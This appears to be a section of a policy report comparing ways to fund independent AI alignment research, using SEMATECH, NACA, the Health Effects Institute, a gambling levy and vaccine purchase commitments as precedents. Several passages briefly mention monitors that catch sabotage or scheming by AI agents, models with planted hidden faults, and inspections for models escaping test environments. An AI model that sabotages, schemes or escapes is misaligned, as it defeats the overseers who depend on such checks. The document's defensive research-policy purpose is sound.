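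A cut in research spending could be a sign of success. Suppose 14 companies each plan to spend $1 million testing the same machine. If they do one test together, they spend $13 million less and learn just as much. Irwin and Klenow thought such sharing explained their result better than the main alternative, that the consortium committed its members to research they would otherwise have left to someone else. They also argued that sharing alone doesn't justify a subsidy, because companies already have a good reason to save money.

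In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang found serious problems with this study. Irwin and Klenow had swapped their results for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets. They had also printed one estimate at about 100 times its correct size, and 12 of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making chips. Flamm and Wang corrected the errors and added data up to 1998, but their own estimates varied a lot with the method and the choice of companies. They concluded that SEMATECH probably did reduce its members' research spending somewhat.

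They disagreed more strongly about what such a reduction would mean. Sharing can lead companies to do more research. Suppose two companies each need $30 million of preliminary research and another $20 million to develop their own product, which would earn $45 million. Each would lose $5 million working alone, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $35 million and comes out $10 million ahead, and their combined research spending rises from nothing to $70 million. A government therefore can't tell from a rise or fall in spending whether its subsidy was worthwhile.

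When the subsidy ended in 1996, the consortium's members kept paying and contributed more than they had before. This is better evidence, and it suggests that the research was valuable to them. It doesn't show what taxpayers got for their money, or whether the consortium would have started without the subsidy.

SEMATECH also had critics. Reason's *Dram Scam* (1992) called its record a warning to governments rather than a model. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that the consortium had turned from developing advanced manufacturing processes to giving grants to equipment makers. The American chip industry recovered, but the dollar had fallen and a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition, so it is hard to say how much SEMATECH contributed.

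A similar consortium for alignment would lack a measure as good as the number of working chips. Intel paid SEMATECH about $17 million a year and believed that the consortium's methods had saved it $200 million to $300 million. An AI lab that paid into a joint alignment programme would find it much harder to work out what it had gained, and a lab that wanted to stop paying could more easily argue that the programme wasn't working.

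### NACA's wind tunnels

The US Congress set up the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, or NACA, in 1915. According to the National Academies, one of its first conclusions was that the country's test facilities were insufficient. Most wind tunnels could hold only small models, and measurements on a model don't always apply to a full-sized aircraft.

NACA responded by building equipment that no company had. In *Model Research*, a history that NASA published, Alex Roland (1985) argues that this equipment shaped the committee's programme as much as its organisation and staff did. In 1927 NACA's Langley laboratory in Virginia opened a wind tunnel big enough for a real engine and propeller. Two years later Congress approved one that could hold a whole aircraft. It cost almost three times as much as all the other buildings from Langley's first 12 years combined.

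NACA's best-known result from this period is a cover, or cowling, for aircraft engines. The cylinders of a radial engine stick out in a ring, where the passing air cools them but also slows the aircraft. Military and company representatives asked NACA whether a cowling could reduce the drag without overheating the engine. Langley began testing cowlings in July 1927 and was sending blueprints to companies for comment by the end of the year. It published the design in November 1928 and chose not to patent it. NACA predicted that the cowling would make an aircraft 14% faster. In February 1929 a Lockheed aircraft fitted with one set a record for crossing the United States, and Lockheed wired NACA that the record would have been "impossible without new cowling". According to Defense Media Network, almost every aircraft with a radial engine had some version of it by 1932.

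Companies had several reasons to welcome this kind of public research. They all had the same problem with drag, and none had a tunnel like Langley's. A company that solved the problem itself could not have kept the solution secret for long, because anyone at an airfield could see the shape of its engine covers. NACA sold no aircraft, so it was not a competitor. Companies still competed on the rest of their designs and on how well they used NACA's results.

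NACA also let companies influence its research without giving them control over it. From 1926 it invited them to an annual conference at Langley, where they could suggest research. But its research director, George Lewis, helped keep company representatives off the committees that set policy on aerodynamics. During the 1920s NACA generally refused to test companies' own designs, partly because it considered its results public property. In 1931 it began to accept such work if nobody else had suitable equipment. The company had to pay twice the estimated cost, and NACA could publish the results if it thought this was in the national interest.

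These terms favoured large companies, which could afford the fees and send people to the conferences. Some Langley staff thought Boeing and Martin were using the laboratory for ordinary product development. Companies' requests also drew NACA towards quick, practical work, although it described its mission as fundamental research.

More seriously, NACA concentrated on what its tunnels could measure. In 1916 it had agreed to leave engine research to the engine industry, and Defense Media Network reports that nobody revisited this until war was approaching. The United States then had to build its first jet engine from a British design. In 1930 the magazine editor Frank Tichenor complained that much of NACA's testing was just measurement for its own sake, "at best a kind of indoor golf". Roland thinks Tichenor exaggerated and reached the wrong overall verdict, but agrees that NACA was better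 at solving known problems than at exploring radical ideas.

We know about NACA's influence mainly from the committee's own records and from how quickly companies adopted its designs. We can't compare those companies with similar ones that didn't have NACA's help. NACA also promoted the cowling heavily in Congress, which approved the new tunnel the year after refusing to pay for it. A British laboratory had developed a simpler engine cover at about the same time, so some improvement would probably have come without NACA. But NACA's design covered more of the engine, and the big tunnel helped NACA develop it.

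Secrecy makes it harder to copy this arrangement for alignment. An aircraft maker gave away little by letting NACA study its engine covers, because its rivals could see the finished aircraft. A frontier lab's most valuable secrets include the weights that an alignment researcher needs to study. Even NACA kept some secrets. Time's *Transport Future View* describes how Lewis told visitors about a new low-drag wing but refused to show it or say how much faster it would make an aircraft.

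### AI's move into companies

Public money and universities supported most early AI research. In 2012, a university group could still lead the field with ordinary equipment. Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto built a program that beat all others at recognising objects in photographs, and trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. The next year, Google bought the small company they had formed. One of the students, Ilya Sutskever, later worked at OpenAI.

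Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured the move in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023):

| | Earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New AI PhDs who took jobs in companies | 21% in 2004 | About 70% in 2020 |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with at least one company author | 22% in 2000 | 38% in 2020 |
| Largest AI models that came from companies | 11% in 2010 | 96% in 2021 |

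Newer figures suggest that companies have kept their lead. Stanford University's annual AI Index found that 71% of new AI PhDs went to work for companies in 2022, so that share may have levelled off. The 2025 edition attributes nearly 90% of 2024's notable models to companies, up from 60% the year before. These percentages aren't comparable with the 96% for 2021, because the Index selects models by importance rather than size.

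Companies took over building large models much faster than publishing research. The 38% figure overstates their share of published research, because it includes a paper even if only one of ten authors works at a company. But it leaves out the research that companies don't publish, and that omission may well be the larger error by now.

Computing power, data and salaries all helped draw AI into companies, and computing power is probably the hardest for a university to match. Ahmed and his co-authors found that companies' models were on average 29 times as large as universities' in 2021. By Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic spent enough on training in 2025 to pay for about 2,700 AI Forge projects at the first round's maximum budget, which excludes computing power.

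The move brought large benefits, but it let one company decide when other researchers could use the work. Biologists had tried for decades to predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, and in 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted most proteins' shapes well enough to be useful. DeepMind let researchers use the system freely and later released more than 200 million predicted structures for anyone to use. But when it published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024, it held back the code. Scientists protested that they couldn't check or build on the work, and DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use six months later.

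Universities lost teachers as well as equipment. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied AI professors who left for companies between 2004 and 2018. Students at the universities these professors left founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. This is better evidence of harm than a count of departures, though start-ups are only one product of good teaching. Nobody can observe what AI would look like if most of the research had stayed in universities, but it would probably be less advanced. People worried about AI might not consider that a loss.

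A larger share of alignment research than of other AI research can still be done without a huge computing budget. Some of it is already moving out of companies. Irving, for example, left company labs for a government institute and then a nonprofit.

### Who owns the equipment?

In all four fields, whoever owned the expensive equipment strongly influenced who could use the results. NACA could publish what it learned because it owned the wind tunnels and companies had no others to use. Celera could charge for its data on a gene only until the public project had sequenced that gene with its own machines. Universities have no such alternative to the AI companies' best models, so those companies' restrictions have no similar end point.

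A government doesn't necessarily need to own a frontier model to change this. NACA didn't build airliners, and a public alignment laboratory could similarly concentrate on test equipment that every lab needs but none has much reason to provide for the others. For example, it could keep a large collection of models in which researchers had planted hidden faults. A lab could test its monitor on these models to find out how many of the faults the monitor caught. The public laboratory would keep some of the models secret but publish the scores.

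NACA's history also shows the weakness of this plan. A laboratory that owns an excellent set of planted faults will tend to study those, even if the most dangerous real faults look different. It would need a separate budget for people who don't use the equipment, and they should include a few who are as difficult to work with as Max Munk. Munk was the brilliant theorist who designed NACA's first important wind tunnel, and his departure left NACA short of original ideas.

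### Do the results stay open?

The Bermuda rules came before most of the sequence data existed, and the funders could enforce them through later grants. It is much easier to agree on openness at that stage than after someone has made a valuable discovery. Celera's data also show that people can be allowed to look at something without being allowed to build on it. An AI lab could publish a detailed paper about a monitoring method and still discourage others from using it, for instance by withholding the code or leaving the licence unclear.

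Companies may be less willing to share the cost of research if everyone gets the results at once. SEMATECH initially had this worry, so it licensed its findings only to members for the first two years and made equipment makers wait a year before selling the machines it had helped develop to non-members. After strong criticism, it dropped both rules but still let members buy new machines six to nine months before others. Its members kept paying, so they probably didn't need as much exclusivity as they first demanded. For alignment, even six months could be too long to wait if the finding concerns a fault in models that people are already using.

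### Can the state still judge the work?

A government that pays others to do research can end up relying on them to judge whether it was any good. In the genome race, the public project's scientists could compare Celera's sequence with their own. NACA's engineers could test a company's claims in their own wind tunnels. The government had less independent evidence about SEMATECH, where company employees did much of the technical work. When federal auditors reviewed the consortium in 1991, they surveyed the members' executives. Most were satisfied, which is useful information about customers but not an independent check on the research.

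Governments have difficulty keeping experts once an industry can pay them more. In 1927, when American aviation was booming, NACA's chairman told Congress that young engineers now went straight into companies, while applicants to NACA had to take a civil service exam and wait. Lewis complained that universities were outbidding NACA too. The UK AI Security Institute has a similar problem.

But NACA still attracted good people because of what they could learn there. According to NASA's history, one MIT graduate turned down a scholarship at Göttingen and fifty job offers in 1929 to take the lowest-paid position available to him, at Langley. He called the job a postgraduate course in the best place in the world to get one. Equipment that researchers can't use anywhere else can partly make up for lower pay.

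## Which arrangements separate the payer from the findings?

The Health Effects Institute, a nonprofit in Boston, has studied the harm from vehicle exhaust since 1980. Its funders include vehicle makers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates them.

In 1977 Congress required vehicle makers to test how their emissions affected health. The companies and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) got on badly, and each produced research to defend its own position. Greenbaum (2022), then president of the Health Effects Institute, calls this "dueling, defensive science" in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*. The EPA's head and the companies' chief executives eventually agreed to jointly fund research that neither side would control.

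### How the Health Effects Institute works

The EPA and the main industry sponsors must both accept the board's members, and no member may currently work for a sponsor. The first chair was Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor President Nixon had ordered fired. The board appoints two scientific committees without consulting the sponsors.

*HEI's Research and Review Processes* describes how the Health Effects Institute divides the work between two committees. The Research Committee invites applications, selects studies and follows their progress, and the board gives final approval to the selection. The Research Committee's role ends when the researchers submit their final report. The Review Committee, which had no part in choosing or supervising the study, then writes a commentary on the study's strengths and weaknesses. This separation helps because people who have backed a study for three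 years have a reason to think it went well.

Greenbaum's testimony to Congress, *Producing Credible Science for Decisions* (2012), adds that at least two biostatisticians take part in each review and that the institute has a contractual right to the underlying data. Researchers must report every analysis they ran, and the institute publishes the report and the commentary together, whatever the result.

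These rules protect well against a sponsor that wants to influence a study's design, bury its results or soften its summary, but less well against one that wants to steer researchers away from a question, because sponsors help set priorities in a five-year plan. The institute also takes no positions on policy, because its board worried that people would read later results as a defence of the institute's earlier positions.

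### The Six Cities reanalysis

The institute's best-known project checked other people's research. *An association between air pollution and mortality in six U.S. cities* (Dockery, Pope and colleagues, 1993) had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. After allowing for smoking and other risks, it found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted (95% confidence interval 8% to 47%). A larger study, of 552,138 adults in an American Cancer Society survey, found a 17% difference in death rates for fine particles.

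In 1997 the EPA used both studies to support new limits on fine particles. Companies and members of Congress demanded the data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. Harvard and the American Cancer Society asked the institute to organise an independent reanalysis instead.

The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes the precautions. The board appointed a panel of nine experts and ruled out anyone who had worked on either study. Thirteen teams applied, and the panel checked the leading candidates for close ties to the original researchers and for research that promoted a position on the new limits. It chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team worked on a secure computer system and had to return or destroy its copies of the original data afterwards. The original researchers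 answered questions and could comment on the results, but did none of the reanalysis.

Krewski's team first had auditors check samples of the data, then repeated the calculations. The auditors found a few errors, but none made much difference. The team's estimates were 28% for the six cities and 18% for the larger study, very close to the original estimates.

The team then tested whether other reasonable methods would make the association disappear. It added information that the first researchers had collected but not used, such as marital status and physical activity. It also built its own air quality dataset for the larger study, because it could not audit the original one. Neither step changed the findings much.

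In other tests, the association shrank when the team allowed for similarities between neighbouring cities or included sulphur dioxide, another pollutant. The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible for the deaths. So the reanalysis supported the EPA's main evidence but also gave the agency's critics a legitimate argument about which pollutants to blame.

### The institute's limits

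The political argument continued after the reanalysis. In August 2013 the House Science Committee's *Committee Investigation into EPA's Secret Science* announced a vote to authorise a subpoena for the data, the committee's first in 21 years. Douglas Dockery told The Harvard Crimson that releasing participants' personal data would be unethical. Independent checking can persuade people who are unsure, but is less likely to persuade opponents who still can't see the data.

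It was also slow, taking 30 researchers three years, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Johnson Expresses Serious Concerns over EPA Subpoena*. An AI model could be obsolete well before such a review finished.

Independence may also make research less useful to the people paying for it. *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a review of the institute by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that both the EPA and the companies considered its work credible and objective. But the EPA rated "at least 44 percent" of the research as highly relevant to current policy. The auditors recommended more open discussion between the agency and the institute.

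Sponsors of the Health Effects Institute (HEI) can't choose its findings, but they can stop funding it. EPA's *Health Effects Institute (2020-2025)* lists a five-year grant of $25 million. The next five-year grant, which began in September 2025, is worth $15 million, according to HigherGov, a database of federal awards. *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) shows that income from the EPA's air pollution grants fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. A five-month gap between the two grants probably explains part of the fall. There is no sign that the EPA was punishing the institute for a result, but the institute's rules would not have prevented it from doing so.

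### An alignment version

A government and the frontier labs could set up a similar institute for alignment. If a lab reported that its monitor caught 99% of sabotage attempts by AI agents, outside reviewers could check a sample of the records and repeat the test. They could then change one assumption at a time, as Krewski's team did, for instance by lengthening the tasks or using attacks that the lab's staff had not written.

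This would be harder for AI than it was for vehicle exhaust. Vehicle makers had a legal duty to test their emissions, which gave them a reason to join. The funding was also spread across more companies. In 2000, 28 companies shared half of the institute's usual budget, so the average company supplied less than 2%. If five AI labs shared half, they would supply an average of 10% each, and a lab that threatened to leave would have more influence.

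The biggest difference is that Harvard was willing to share its data, while a lab may not want reviewers to examine its models. The founding agreement would therefore have to specify what reviewers could do with the models and how soon they could start. If the lab could decide this case by case, it would still control which of its claims reviewers could check.

### A voluntary industry fund

AI companies have already tried pooling money without a government partner. In late 2023, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched the AI Safety Fund with these companies and several philanthropists. The fund had just over $10 million. A separate nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, managed it at first, which gave the grants some independence from the companies.

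That distance did not last, because Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing and the Forum took over the fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals, that received more than $5 million in total. One grant paid Apollo Research, a nonprofit, to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents. Many of the other grants funded work on biological threats and cybersecurity.

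Manifund dates these grants to December 2025. It had found no new ones by November 2026 and thinks the fund is winding down. The Forum has not announced a closure and says the remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent problems.

The companies continued to support some outside research. Several joined the Alignment Project, and Google DeepMind helped launch a call for research, worth up to $10 million, on the safety of interacting AI systems. But nothing obliged them to keep the Forum's AI Safety Fund going, and each could gain from research that the others paid for. Every year, vehicle makers give the Health Effects Institute about half of what the fund raised in total, even though AI companies are spending far more on their technology.

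Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pool money for outside assessments of their models. It cites the energy company Enron, whose auditors depended on it for fees, as a warning. A common fund would let an assessor criticise a company without losing that company's business. But if contributions were voluntary, a company that disliked its assessment could stop paying.

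### A compulsory levy

A levy requires every company in the industry to pay. Britain introduced one for gambling in April 2025. Before that, researchers applied to charities such as GambleAware, which often relied on voluntary donations from gambling companies.

Under the new system, operators pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of their gross gambling yield, which is what they keep after paying winnings but before operating costs. Lewis Silkin's *Statutory levy and online slot stake limits to be introduced* (2024) says the rate depends partly on how much harmful gambling is associated with each activity. The Gambling Commission, a regulator, collects the money. The UK government's *Statutory gambling levy* reports that the levy raised just under £120 million this year for research, prevention and treatment. A fifth is for research, or £22.1 million for 2025–26, according to the University of Glasgow's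 *UK’s largest independent gambling harms research centre launches*.

Gambling companies no longer decide whether researchers get paid, but some critics still worry about which questions get studied. Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy* describes fears among academics and campaigners that a new £10 million research centre would study topics that suited the industry. These fears concerned a plan and are not evidence about its results. Still, a government that collects a levy also needs a good way to choose what to study.

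Profits would be a poor base for an AI levy, since a lab that was losing money would pay nothing however powerful its models were. Revenue is easy to audit, but a company could train a dangerous model before it had anything to sell. A levy on computing spending would cover both kinds of company, although the rules would have to stop a lab from avoiding it by having a partner buy the chips.

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure. Suppose all the companies covered by the levy spend three times that, $120 billion. This total is an assumption, but it shows roughly what the gambling rates would raise:

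| Rate | From Anthropic, per year | From the whole industry, per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | $40m | $120m |
| 0.5% | $200m | $600m |
| 1.1% | $440m | $1.32bn |

At the lowest rate, Anthropic alone would pay slightly more each year than the Alignment Project has raised in total. At 0.5%, the industry would provide about a third as much as philanthropists expect to give to AI safety in 2026, and more than any single foundation except Coefficient Giving. Each company would pay less than it spends on computing in two days. An alignment fund could not spend $600 million well in its first year, so a government might start at 0.1% and raise the rate as the field grew.

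A levy also has drawbacks. It takes legislation, and companies could lobby to lower the rate. If one country charged it on computing within its borders, companies might build their data centres elsewhere. The fund's income would also fall if governments slowed AI development, which would give its managers a mild financial interest in the industry's growth.

Some companies might accept a tax that their rivals also had to pay. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic suggested a tax on AI companies, though to help people who lose their jobs to AI, not to pay for research.

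### A third of research budgets

Yoshua Bengio and 24 co-authors asked for much more in *Science* in 2024, calling on major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. A third of Anthropic's estimated training costs in 2025 would be nearly $1.4 billion, more than twice what all the funders on Manifund's list gave that year.

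The problem is deciding what counts as safety work. Suppose a lab with a $3 billion research budget spends $2 billion on the initial training of new models, $800 million on preference training, and $200 million on interpretability and tests for hidden aims. If preference training counts, the lab already spends a third of its budget on safety and doesn't have to change anything. If it doesn't count, the lab spends less than 7%. Either answer is defensible, since preference training serves both safety and sales.

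"Ethical use" widens the category further. The article's research agenda includes making AI reflect the values of the many groups it affects, a worthwhile aim that only partly overlaps with alignment. A company could meet the target while neglecting the research it least wanted to do.

Even with a strict definition, the company would still choose the projects and control the results. A government could deal with both problems by letting an outside auditor decide which spending counts and requiring companies to pay any shortfall into an independent fund. The lab in the example would then owe $800 million. A lab facing that bill would fight hard over definitions, so a target of 5% or 10% with a strict definition might produce more useful research than a target of a third with a loose one.

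### Prizes and purchase commitments

A funder that offers a prize describes the result it wants and pays whoever achieves it, so it doesn't have to guess which team or method is best. An advance purchase commitment works similarly, except that the funder promises to buy a product, often one that doesn't exist yet.

The best-known commitment of this kind was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. It was killing hundreds of thousands of young children a year, mostly in poor countries, where companies expected to earn little. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to the scheme, which opened in 2009. Companies that joined agreed to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. The scheme paid them another $3.50 for each early dose.

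A company's share of the fund depended on how much of the target of 200 million doses a year it promised to supply. One that promised 30 million doses a year could get 15% of the money, or $225 million. That would pay the extra $3.50 per dose on about 64 million doses, roughly a fifth of what the company would supply over the ten years. It therefore got most of its reward early, when it had to pay for new factories.

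GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer signed up in 2010, and well over 100 million children have since had the vaccine. The economist Michael Kremer, who helped develop the idea, and two colleagues found that the vaccine spread through poor countries faster than the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. But both companies' vaccines were already close to approval when the scheme opened, so the scheme is decent evidence that a commitment can increase supply, but much weaker evidence that one can bring about an invention.

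In alignment, a government could promise the developer of a monitor $20 million for each of the first ten companies that used it on their AI agents for a year. To qualify, the monitor would have to catch 99% of planted sabotage with very few false alarms, and an independent laboratory would keep the test cases secret. The government would spend nothing if nobody succeeded, and at most $200 million. Paying for use rather than invention would give developers a reason to build a monitor that companies could run in practice.

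The difficulty is writing a test that models can't recognise. A target set today could also be obsolete by the time someone meets it, and a funder that changes the target may lose the trust of teams that have already spent money. Small nonprofits and universities can't easily wait three years to be paid, so they would need grants as well. In theoretical work, often nobody can describe the useful result until someone finds it.

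Prizes can also reward companies for giving access. Manifund describes a prize of $5 million to $20 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund for starting inspections between frontier labs. Before a model's release, the inspectors would look for security risks such as leaks or the model escaping its test environment. The money is probably too little to persuade a reluctant lab, though it could cover much of the cost for a willing one. The inspectors' independence will depend on who supervises them and whether they can publish what they find.

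### Focused research organisations

A focused research organisation is a temporary body, usually a nonprofit, with a full-time team and one specific goal. It suits work that needs more engineering than a university group can manage but won't make enough money for a company. *Fund Organizations, Not Projects* (Reinhardt, 2022) puts the usual budget at $50 million over five years.

One example is the Lean FRO, which started in 2023 with philanthropic money and a five-year plan. It improves Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Mathematicians and AI companies now use Lean widely. Lean was already growing before 2023, so its wide use is not all due to the organisation, but neither academic careers nor product sales offer much reward for steadily maintaining shared software.

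The fixed term could protect the findings too. If a funder commits the full budget at the start and nobody expects a renewal, the funder can't threaten to withhold the next grant. This protection fails if the funder pays in instalments and can stop at will. The staff will also need new jobs when the term ends, and many alignment researchers would look for them at the labs.

Reinhardt thinks funders should generally support organisations instead of individual projects, because researchers need to move money as they learn. He proposes that the US National Science Foundation match philanthropic gifts to 5 to 15 research organisations, at a cost of $100 million a year for ten years. The match would range from one to ten times the private money, depending on the number of donors. In alignment, such a match would give organisations a good reason to seek donors besides Coefficient Giving.

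An independent board would grade each organisation every year. A failing grade would end its support immediately, and the best organisations could eventually get $50 million a year indefinitely. Researchers might worry about pleasing the board instead of a donor, but the board's members would at least come from several kinds of institution.

An alignment organisation of this type could spend five years building a collection of models with planted faults, then give it to a public laboratory. Outsiders could see whether the organisation had succeeded. The format is much less suitable for agent foundations or learning theory, where the goal may change several times in five years.

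### How the arrangements compare

The scores below are judgements about each arrangement as it might be applied to alignment research. Several would change if a government combined arrangements, for instance by using a levy to pay for an institute with separate research and review committees.

| Criterion | Joint institute | Voluntary industry fund | Compulsory levy | Prize or purchase commitment | Focused research organisation |
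| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scale | Fair: government and industry share the cost, but either can cut its payments | Weak: the AI Safety Fund raised only about $10m | Strong: a 0.5% rate could raise hundreds of millions a year | Fair: the reward can be large, but teams need money before they win it | Fair: about $50m each, and every one needs a capable leader |
| Speed | Weak: careful review can take years | Fair: it needs no new law, but companies can let it lapse | Weak: it needs legislation before any money arrives | Fair: a funder can announce one quickly, but results may take years | Fair: a full-time team works fast once somebody has recruited it |
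| Access | Fair: the founding agreement can guarantee it, if labs sign | Fair: labs can offer their models along with money, but may refuse | Weak: payment doesn't oblige a lab to open its models | Fair: a reward for use encourages labs to test outside tools | Weak: the team must negotiate with each lab |
| Independence | Strong: sponsors choose neither the studies nor the reviewers | Weak: the companies' own forum manages the money | Strong: a company can't stop paying because of a bad result | Fair: the funder can't choose the winner but does choose the test | Fair: the team needs no renewal, but its funder approves the goal |
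| Variety | Fair: open competitions, but within an agreed plan | Weak: a small fund with narrow calls | Strong: there is enough money to support many approaches | Fair: any method can win, but only for one target | Weak: each organisation pursues one goal |
| Accountability | Strong: it publishes every result with a critical commentary | Weak: companies need not explain why they stop | Fair: ministers answer for it, but may also steer it | Strong: outsiders can compare the result with the published target | Fair: the goal and deadline are public, but the team answers mainly to its donor |
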